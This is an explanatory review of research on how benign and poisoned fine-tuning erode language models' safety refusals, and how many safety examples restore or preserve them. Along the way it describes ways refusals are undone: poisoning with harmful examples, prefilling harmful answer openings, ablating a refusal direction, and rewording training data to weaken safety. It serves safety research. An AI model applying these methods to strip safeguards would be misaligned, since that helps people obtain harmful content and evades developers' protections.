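# How much safety data is needed to protect fine-tuned language models

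## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a customer's own examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general chat model to answer patients in a clinical tone, and a software firm might do it to get code in its house style. The original model has usually had safety training, in which its developers taught it to refuse requests for things such as malware, hate speech and weapons instructions. Fine-tuning often weakens those refusals, even when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, with experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A common countermeasure is to add safety examples to the training data, typically harmful requests answered with refusals. The practical question is how many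 of these examples are needed.

### What a customer does

By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning to customers or had announced plans to, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer builds a dataset of example prompts and desired outputs, uploads it, starts a training job on a base model, and evaluates the result. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down. Open-weight models can be fine-tuned without such a service, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) and train them. Most of the evidence on safety data comes from open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

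Each training example has the shape of a short conversation. In the format that Qi and colleagues adopted from OpenAI's service, it holds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user message, and the response that the model should learn to give. Training changes the weights so that these target responses become more probable. Write s for the system prompt, u for the user message and a for the target response of example i, θ for the weights of the aligned checkpoint (the safety-trained model as it was before customization) and Δθ for the change in them. Training then looks for the Δθ that minimizes

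−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

This sum includes terms for safety only if the customer adds safety examples to the dataset. If the dataset contains only cooking questions, every term is about cooking answers, and training does not penalize any side effect on the model's refusals.

The customer or the service also chooses a few settings. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference defines an epoch as one full pass through the dataset. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In small runs, LoRA also weakens refusals much less than full fine-tuning does.

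### Safety examples and their three jobs

A safety example has the same format as any other training example. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which the user asks how to deface Mount Rushmore and the target response declines to give instructions for damaging a national monument. Training on this pair makes that refusal more likely and, if the training generalizes, makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests too.

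Safety examples can serve three purposes. They can instill safety in a model that lacks it, such as one that has learned to follow instructions but never to decline them. They can preserve safety during customization, usually by being mixed into the customer's data so that the model trains on both together. They can also restore safety afterwards, when the weakened model is briefly trained again on safety examples. These purposes require different amounts of data, and the number of examples that restores refusals may be far too small to instill them in a model that never had them. The amount needed also depends on the customer's data. In benign fine-tuning the data are harmless, but in poisoned fine-tuning they include harmful requests with compliant answers, so the safety examples have to outweigh direct training to comply.

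Researchers state the amount of safety data in several ways, and converting between them requires further information. The simplest is a count of safety examples. Another is the mixing ratio, which is the share of safety examples in the whole fine-tuning set. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples, a ratio of just under 1%. That comes to about 72 safety examples for their dataset of 7,168 mathematics problems and about 102 for their dataset of 10,240 sentence-completion items. Other experimenters replace task examples with safety examples, which keeps the training run the same length. The choice hardly matters at a 1% ratio, but at 50%, adding safety examples doubles the length of training, while replacing task examples removes half the task data.

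The number of training steps, which grows with both the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it, may also affect safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 examples for five epochs (passes over the data) in batches of 20, which took 25 steps (weight updates). With 5,000 examples, the same settings would take 1,250 steps. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that if two datasets differ in size and everything else stays the same, a difference in safety may come from the content of the data or just from the number of training steps.

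### Measuring harm and over-refusal

The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR), or how often the model answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. The experimenter sends the model a fixed list of such requests, a second language model judges each answer safe or unsafe, and the ASR is the percentage judged unsafe. The name is a little misleading because most of these tests use direct requests in plain English, without the special wording of a jailbreak.

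One widely used list is HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues compiled from the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and reported both the average and the share of answers that got a 5. Researchers call such an average a harmful score or harmfulness score, and the scale varies from paper to paper. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 requests in 44 categories and yields a fulfilment rate, which is in effect another ASR. Some papers report refusal rates, where higher is safer.

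A model's attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the test used. Guo and colleagues measured 6% to 7% on HEx-PHI for standard instruct models (models that their developers have trained to follow instructions and released for general use), but about 55% for such a model on StrongREJECT, another list of harmful requests. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, found that Llama-2 7B Chat complied with none of the requests in the Harmful Instructions set and 19% of those in the Harmful Questions set, under the same judge. A judge may also count a harmless response as compliance. When Fraser and colleagues asked a small fine-tuned Llama model for insults to use on a relative, it produced a muddled sentence about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfilling the request.

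A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They often use XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to shoot a photo. The Llama-2 model that Eiras and colleagues started from had an ASR of zero on Harmful Instructions, but it also refused 78% of 50 XSTest questions. Safety examples can increase over-refusal further, so a low ASR after safety training is a good result only if over-refusal remains acceptable.

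### The damage from a hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues report some of the starkest figures for benign fine-tuning. They started with the standard releases of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with versions they had given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, and tested it on HEx-PHI with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The full fine-tuning runs used five epochs and a learning rate of 0.00005, and the results are averages over two random seeds.

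Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the standard Llama model from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of the Qwen model from 7.3% to 63.6%. With 100 Dolly examples, the ASR rose to 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. Nearly all the loss of refusals happened within the first 100 examples. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the ASR was slightly lower than after 100, at 71.2% for Llama and 57.9% for Qwen. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to a disturbance in the last layers of the network, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

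The fine-tuning recipe was rough, which affects how well the results apply to a company that fine-tunes more carefully. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the same 100 examples and to 28.0%, close to chance, after 5,000. A company that checked its model's general abilities would have noticed the drop. But the Qwen model lost less than five points on MMLU after 100 examples while its ASR rose by 56 points, so general damage cannot fully explain the loss of safety.

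The random seed also affects how much a model's harmfulness rises. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five seeds. Harmfulness rose in every case, but by different amounts. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the SORRY-Bench requests, depending only on the seed. That nine-point spread is small compared with a jump from 6% to 75%, but large compared with many of the differences between protective methods, which often come from a single run.

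The one closed model in their study, GPT-4o-mini, instead became slightly safer when they trained it on the same data through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safeguards during training or when the model answers. If so, customers of such a service get some protection without supplying any safety data, unlike people who train open models themselves.

### Do narrow tasks do the same harm?

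Alpaca and Dolly consist of open-ended instructions, so training on them gives a model practice in doing whatever the user wants. Many companies fine-tune for narrower tasks, such as classifying documents or solving one type of problem, where each question has a correct answer. Eiras and colleagues tested whether this kind of data also weakens safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat for one epoch on each of seven task datasets, including school mathematics, true-or-false questions and sentence completion. With the usual format for each task, the attack success rate (ASR) on Harmful Instructions stayed at 0% for all seven, and the ASR on Harmful Questions fell below the original 19%. For comparison, they cite an ASR on Harmful Instructions of 16.1% after one epoch on Alpaca and 12.1% after one epoch on Dolly. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on questions about everyday physical tasks, had an ASR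 of 0.19%. They concluded that benign users were "unlikely to accidentally obtain harmful models" in this way.

In their own experiments, that result depended heavily on the format of the data. When they had another language model rewrite the same physical-task questions as instructions with full-sentence answers, the ASR of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 rose to 29.4%. They describe this as a trick for malicious users and expect honest users to avoid it because task accuracy dropped by about eleven points. But a company that wants a conversational assistant might well write its data in that style for innocent reasons.

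Zhang and colleagues dispute the conclusion outright. They fine-tuned three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on seven tasks with 6,861 to 10,240 examples each, at learning rates of 2e-5 and 2e-4. The higher rate weakened safety substantially more in all three models and on most of the tasks. Mistral, the least safe before fine-tuning, became much less safe even at the lower rate. The table gives the ASR after one epoch of LoRA training at the higher rate, without any safety examples. Each figure is an average over HEx-PHI and two similar tests, HarmBench and DirectHarm4, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

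| Task data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 31.0% | 15.6% | 90.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 15.5% | 21.1% | 84.3% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 21.4% | 20.5% | 75.6% |
| Commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande) | 16.5% | 21.1% | 77.1% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 14.9% | 17.5% | 74.6% |
| Code generation (Magicoder) | 28.5% | 20.7% | 81.9% |
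| English–Chinese translation (DocBlocks) | 14.0% | 16.9% | 67.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the ASR on DirectHarm4 was 12.75% for Llama, 9.5% for Qwen and 65.5% for Mistral. These figures cover only one of the three tests, so subtracting them from those in the table gives only a rough idea of the damage. The damage to Llama and Qwen looks moderate and far smaller than what Guo and colleagues saw with open-ended instructions and full fine-tuning.

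Three of the datasets (GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) appear in both studies, so the choice of task can't be the main reason the results disagree. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier work used a model with unusually strong safety training and a cautious learning rate. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different test requests and judges, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The comparison of learning rates within the newer study is firmer evidence, and it agrees with Qi and colleagues' observation that larger learning rates generally did more harm in benign fine-tuning. The higher rate also gave better accuracy on most of the tasks, so a company that tunes its settings for task performance alone will tend to choose those that weaken safety the most.

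The effect of fine-tuning on safety can be unpredictable even within a single field, such as medicine. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing safety damage from fine-tuning, reports a test in which a Llama-3.2-3B model was trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench dropped from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. The drop in refusals may be partly because consultations are conversations, closer in form to Alpaca than to a multiple-choice test. Among published medical models, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training consistently improved safety in UltraMedical but worsened it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

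## Why a few examples can restore refusals

A model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning can often regain them from a handful of safety examples, and in some experiments it needed only one. A common explanation is that fine-tuning erases very little of what the model had learned about harm. If it erased that knowledge, recovery from so few examples would be hard to explain. On this account, the model still recognizes a harmful request in its middle layers, and fine-tuning disturbs only the later computation that turns this recognition into the opening words of a refusal. A few safety examples can then restore that computation without teaching the model what is harmful. The evidence for this account is uneven, and some of the most striking results are weaker evidence than they seem.

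### Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up to the 2023 work on fine-tuning damage, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

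To see how far into an answer safety training changes a model's predictions, they compared each safety-trained model with its base model, which had no safety training. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests, then fed those answers to both models. At every token, they measured how much the models' predictions for the next token differed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model therefore continues it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

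Training can make a harmful answer very rare by pushing only the probability of its first token close to zero, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ordinary safety training also provides little incentive to change later tokens. People who write model answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a set of bomb instructions, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning never reaches the harmful continuation that would be penalized. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that gradient descent keeps changing mainly the early positions no matter how many steps it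 takes.

Fine-tuning also does its damage in the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, the gradients were largest there, where the model's tendency to refuse conflicted most with the training answers. The attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A training rule that kept the first tokens' probabilities close to their original values prevented most of this damage, which is good evidence that these tokens play a causal role. Since six updates can remove refusals, it is at least plausible that a similar number can restore them.

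### What survives benign fine-tuning

That experiment used poisoned data, whereas Guo and colleagues studied benign fine-tuning and looked inside the model to find where refusals fail. They mainly compared a model given extra safety training on about 10,000 examples with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

One of their tools was Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to its weights. Small changes of equal size to the weights can alter the probability of a refusal a lot or hardly at all, depending on their direction. For each block of weights, they took 100 harmful requests with refusals as the target answers, computed the gradient g of each refusal's log-probability, and averaged the matrices ggᵀ. The eigenvalues of that average, ordered from largest to smallest, give the sensitivity along each of its main directions.

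Refusals depended on fewer directions than ordinary knowledge did, though the difference was one of degree. In the baseline Llama-3.1-8B model, the strongest direction in each block accounted for 49.1% of the sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27.1% for correct answers to 100 science questions. These figures are pooled over all blocks and count only the top 64 directions. The gap was smaller for the top five directions combined, at 65.7% against 51.6%. It was larger near the output, where the strongest direction in the second-to-last layer accounted for 71.8% of the sensitivity for refusals and 22.3% for science answers.

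After the 100 Alpaca examples, the sensitivity of refusals rose 11.2-fold in one module of the final layer but kept falling in the middle layers. The sensitivity of science answers rose only about 1.2-fold in the final layer. Guo and colleagues interpret this as damage to a narrow route from recognition to refusal. But part of the rise simply reflects the loss of refusals, because the gradient toward a fixed refusal is small while the model already gives that refusal and grows once it stops. The location of the rise is therefore more informative than its size.

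They also scored possible first words of the answer at each layer, by applying the model's final decoding step to that layer's internal state at the point where the answer begins. They then computed a refusal margin, the score of the best refusal word minus the score of the best compliant word. In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive near the output. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. This is the most direct support for the idea that the refusal signal survives benign fine-tuning but is outweighed by the signal to comply.

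Other work makes the first step of the account, that a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful content, more plausible. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states at the tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn cleanly separate harmful from harmless content, even when someone inserts those tokens deep into an answer. This evidence is indirect because the paper studies long harmful answers, not fine-tuning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that changing one direction in a chat model's internal activations can turn refusal on or off. Removing the direction largely disabled refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

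To test cause and effect, Guo and colleagues swapped internal states between their two models. They ran the fine-tuned model on a harmful request, replaced its state after a given layer with the safety-trained model's state for the same request, and then ran the remaining layers. A swap at the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and the reverse swap made the safety-trained model's margin negative. These results are less informative than those from earlier layers, because only a normalization step and the conversion into word scores follow the final layer. Swapping the state there almost guarantees that the model will produce the other model's first word. Swaps at earlier layers restored less of the margin, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers push even the safety-trained model's intermediate states toward compliance. Part of the shortfall may also have arisen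 because each swap changed the state at only one position, leaving the fine-tuned model's own states in the rest of the text.

In a simpler test that changed nothing inside the fine-tuned model, Guo and colleagues started every answer with a fixed refusal opening such as "I'm sorry" and let the model continue. This cut the HEx-PHI ASR from 85.70% to 34.85% for the Llama model with extra safety training on 256 examples, and from 59.60% to 2.12% for the one with extra training on about 10,000. An apology contains no information about what is harmful, so they concluded that the model must still have had that information.

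The conclusion does not follow, because Qi and colleagues had already run much the same test on models with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of HEx-PHI requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained on enough ordinary text learns that people who apologize for not doing something rarely go on to do it. A good result on the prefix test therefore shows that a model can continue a refusal, which it may have learned to do before its safety training. The gap between 34.85% and 2.12% is better evidence that some effect of safety training outlasted the fine-tuning. The same opening was far more effective on the model with more safety training, so some effect probably did last, although this compares only two models.

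### What one example's gradient contains

Even if only the link needs repair, it is not obvious why an example about one kind of harm should restore refusals for the others. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *DataRx*, studied this question in *Safety at One Shot*. They examined the gradient of a single safety example, which is the change to the weights that would make its refusal more likely.

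For each weight matrix this gradient is also a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ. Each piece is one direction of change, and its singular value σ gives its strength. The cumulative energy ratio is the share of the gradient's total squared strength that the k strongest pieces hold:

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²).

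For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio was 0.85 at k = 10 and 0.92 at k = 20. At k = 20, it was 0.86 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.94 for Mistral-7B and 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B. The matrices have thousands of dimensions, so most of the push toward refusal lies in very few of them. It is less clear whether this is specific to safety. Each token of a training example adds a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, so any short text produces a low-rank gradient, and the published ratios don't compare refusals with harmless texts of the same length.

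An intervention by Zhang and colleagues gives firmer support. They changed the weights of poisoned models using only the k strongest directions of the safety gradient, scaled by a coefficient α. They give k = 20 in the main text and k = 50 in the appendix as enough to return safety to its earlier level. Both values are small, so a change in a few directions can restore refusals. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples, the ASR stayed fairly high when α was small and dropped sharply once α passed 0.8. Above about 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests.

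They then asked whether one example pushes the weights the same way as many examples would. Let U hold the main directions of a single example's gradient, and Ū those of the average gradient over the whole safety set, for which they had collected 256 examples. Their overlap score is

φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / min(rank U, rank Ū),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 when the two sets of directions have nothing in common and 1 when one set contains the other. For the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a refusal, the score was 0.85 on Llama-2, 0.88 on Llama-3.1, 0.91 on Mistral and 0.94 on Qwen. A vaguer request, "How can I cause damage?", scored 0.75 on Llama-2. If these scores mean what they appear to mean, one refusal can stand in for hundreds because nearly all refusals ask for the same change to the weights.

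The paper also offers a theorem on how quickly the repair converges. Let L be the training loss on the safety data, L* its lowest possible value and η the step size. The theorem assumes that in the neighbourhood of each step a matrix H bounds the curvature of L, that the largest eigenvalue of H is at most ℓ, and that its effective rank, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most r. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*), which says that the loss is never flat unless it is already at its minimum. If η is at most 1/(ℓr), each step of gradient descent then satisfies

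L(θₜ₊₁) − L* ≤ (1 − μη)(L(θₜ) − L*).

The excess loss shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and the number of steps needed to bring it below ε grows as r(ℓ/μ) log((L(θ₀) − L*)/ε), which does not include the number of parameters. Consistent with this, repairing Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each poisoned with 100 harmful examples, took no more than 10 epochs.

The theorem does not show that low rank makes repair fast. The proof bounds the term gᵀHg, where g is now the gradient of L, by ℓr‖g‖². But ℓ already bounds the largest eigenvalue of H, so gᵀHg is at most ℓ‖g‖² whatever the rank. Using this tighter bound removes the factor r and gives a textbook result that is just as independent of the number of parameters and guarantees faster convergence. The fast convergence comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz assumption. The theorem is also about the loss on the safety data,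 so it does not show whether a model trained on one refusal will refuse other requests. The overlap scores are the relevant evidence for that.

### Curvature and the disputed safety subspace

If refusals depend on a few directions among billions, benign fine-tuning ought to miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from this puzzle. A random update to n weights has only about d/n of its squared length inside any given set of d directions, which is next to nothing when n is in the billions. Their answer is that training follows a curved path. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned checkpoint θ*. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

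θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g + … .

The first term can be almost orthogonal to the safety-sensitive directions, but the second, which describes how the gradient changes during fine-tuning, may point directly along them.

The theory applies when three conditions all hold. Safety must be sensitive to only a few directions, the initial gradient must be nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path toward them. Movement into the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as t². Because the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. That would explain why safety can seem stable for a while and then collapse. The theory also fits a result from Guo and colleagues, who picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. For the Llama model with 256 extra safety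 examples, fine-tuning on these 100 still raised the HEx-PHI ASR to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples.

The proof applies in a small neighbourhood of the aligned checkpoint and, in its main version, assumes that this checkpoint is already perfect at the safety skill in question. To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, larger overlap generally went with more harmful answers. However, a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data raised the Llama model's score from 1.11 to 3.70, although its overlap was not unusually large. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. The overlap score describes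 only where training ended up, so the experiments do not test the bending of the path or the t⁴ law. The researchers say that the second-order calculation still takes too much computation.

The theory describes how refusals are lost, but it also allows for repair with little data, since a small movement along a few sensitive directions could be undone by a small movement back. It fits poorly with part of the routing account. Springer and colleagues place safety in a region of sharp curvature, whereas Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive over most of the network, until fine-tuning sharpened the last layers again. Both teams find that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, but they differ on how sharp those directions are in a well-trained model.

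Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, raise a more basic objection, that these directions are not specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they found the strongest directions in the weight difference between the base and aligned models, then examined how later fine-tuning changed the weights along them. These directions affected both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. When the researchers kept only the part of a harmful update that lay in the top half of the directions, Llama-2-7B scored 2.61 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, against 2.15 for an equal number of random directions. When they did the same with an update from mathematics training, accuracy was also slightly higher than with random directions, at 26% against 25%. In a second experiment, they mixed 20% harmful data into mathematics training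 and then removed the strongest alignment directions from the resulting update. This reduced accuracy as well as harmfulness, so the harmful part could not be removed on its own.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the directions of different updates, using the same overlap formula as Zhang and colleagues. If a separate safety subspace existed, the alignment update and a harmful update should share it, since one builds refusals and the other destroys them. Instead, the largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. Ponkshe and colleagues also reported the overlap expected by chance, which for two random subspaces is the larger one's dimension divided by that of the whole space. An average gradient over many examples can span a large part of the space, so chance alone might produce a high score. The one-example study reported overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94 without such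 a baseline, so it is hard to know how much of that overlap is due to safety.

Still, the two sets of results can both be right. As Ponkshe and colleagues point out, a particular model can have directions that strongly control refusal without having a stable subspace that encodes only safety. They studied only linear subspaces and did not test repair. To restore refusals, training on a safety example only has to move the model in directions that increase them, even if those directions also serve other purposes. Moving the model in those directions may also change its other behavior, and the over-refusal that appeared when α was too large is one sign of this.

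### Refusals are only part of safe behaviour

The evidence that a few examples are enough comes almost entirely from tests that use direct harmful requests. These tests mostly measure how the answer begins. A model can have an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero on them without any safety training, as the base models given an apology to start their answers showed. We would therefore expect ASR to fall quickly even if the repair did little more than bring back the apology.

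Repair may also return a model to a state that was never very robust. Before anyone fine-tuned it, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered almost no direct harmful requests, but when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, it continued the answer 42.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues reduced this rate to 2.8% by training the model on ordinary instructions and 256 examples of a different kind, in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. That is still a small dataset, so making refusals more robust doesn't necessarily take much data. But these examples were made for the purpose, and an ordinary refusal doesn't train a model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

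Newer training methods place more of the safety behaviour after the opening words of a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their differences from the base model stay high throughout the reasoning and the final answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before making a decision, and the changes from training are spread over the assessment and peak around the decision. If fine-tuning damaged this behaviour, restoring an opening apology might leave much of the damage in place. The repairs with a few examples described above used models with conventional safety training, so they don't show how much data models trained with these newer methods would need.

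Some safe behaviour does not involve refusing. Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a collection of skills, including refusal, medical accuracy and factual correctness, that fine-tuning can damage separately. A medical assistant that has started to recommend dangerous doses needs to relearn the right ones, and an example of refusing to help someone get past a security system does not contain that information. Guo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also repaired models whose developers had already taught them to refuse, so their results do not show how much data it takes to teach refusal in the first place.

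## How many safety examples to mix into the training data

A company can mix safety examples into its training data instead of repairing the model afterwards. Published recommendations mostly fall between 1% and 10% of the training set. They are hard to compare because some are based on models that had never learned to refuse and others on models that already had.

### How the mixing ratio weights the loss

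Suppose a training set of N examples contains rN safety examples and (1 − r)N task examples, and write L_task and L_safety for the average loss on each kind. The average loss over the whole set is then

(1 − r) L_task + r L_safety = (1 − r)(L_task + λ L_safety), where λ = r/(1 − r).

The factor 1 − r does not change where the minimum lies, so training on the mixture amounts to minimizing L_task + λ L_safety. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) writes the objective in this form. The weight λ is the number of safety examples divided by the number of task examples. When safety examples make up 3% of the mixture, λ is 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, so the safety loss has about 1/32 the weight of the task loss. At 10%, λ is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A company with 20,000 task examples would add about 620 safety examples to reach 3%, or about 2,220 to reach 10%.

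Safety examples can still matter at a weight of one thirty-second, because they produce larger gradients once fine-tuning begins to weaken the model's refusals. A model without refusal training has a high loss on them from the start, and it has to learn to refuse from those same few examples.

The formula also assumes that every example counts equally. If the training software averages the loss over tokens instead, long answers count for more. If refusals are 20 tokens long and task answers are 200, refusals that make up 10% of the examples contain only about 1% of the tokens, and λ falls from 0.11 to 0.011.

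Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved a bound on how much safety a model can lose under this objective. Their safety gap G is the fine-tuned model's average loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss that any model could reach there. Let D and μ be the distributions of requests and answers in the original safety data, and D̂ and μ̂ those of the safety data that the company mixes in. Let C be the largest size that the log-probability of an answer can have. Their proof gives

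G ≤ 2C/λ + 2C‖D̂ − D‖₁ + 2C E‖μ̂ − μ‖₁ + E[KL(μ ‖ μ̂)],

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and E averages over requests from D. The last three terms measure how far the company's safety data differ from the original, and no choice of λ reduces them. The first term follows from a short argument. A fully trained model cannot have a higher mixed loss than a model that always gives the answers in μ̂. Any excess loss on the safety data must therefore be offset by a gain on the task, and C limits how large that gain can be. Dividing the limit by λ gives the term. Raising the ratio from 3% to 10% shrinks it from about 65C to 18C.

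Those values are too large to help anyone choose how much safety data to use. If no log-probability exceeds C in size, then G cannot exceed C either, whatever the training data. The first term alone is larger than C until λ passes 2, which would take a training set that is two-thirds safety examples. At the ratios people use, the theorem is correct but does not limit G any further. It supports the idea that more weight on safety should help, but not any particular amount.

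The theorem also doesn't give a number of examples, because it describes whole distributions and a model trained to the optimum. A companion theorem shows that the drop in task performance is at most λ times the disagreement between safety answers and task answers, counted only over requests that occur in both datasets. Mathematics problems and requests for weapons instructions do not overlap, so this bound is zero for any λ. But a model flexible enough to satisfy these assumptions could fit both datasets perfectly, and then even a tiny λ would be enough. In practice the amount matters because training is short and the model has to generalize from a limited sample of refusals to new requests, and the theorems don't cover either condition. The experiments didn't test refusals either. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with general instructions in place of safety data and measured the loss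 on those instructions.

### Counts for models that had never learned to refuse

Much of the later work builds on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They used LoRA to train the base versions of LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B for up to four epochs on 20,000 Alpaca instructions mixed with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They made the safety examples by turning questions from an Anthropic collection of attacks on chatbots into instructions and having GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, most of them refusals.

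Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions in one test. Its harmfulness scores, assigned by a separately trained model, began to fall with as few as 100 safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues judged 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data, enough to reduce harmfulness substantially. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. The other two models tested behaved similarly, but the researchers did not establish whether larger models need more examples.

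Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added results for small numbers of safety examples. They trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA for three epochs on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus random samples from the published version of Bianchi's safety data, which has 2,483 examples. The table gives averages over ten random draws. The harm score runs from 0 to 4 and is based on 700 harmful requests from the BeaverTails evaluation set. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on SALAD-Bench requests reworded as attacks.

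| Safety examples added | Share of the mix | Harm score (0–4) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% |
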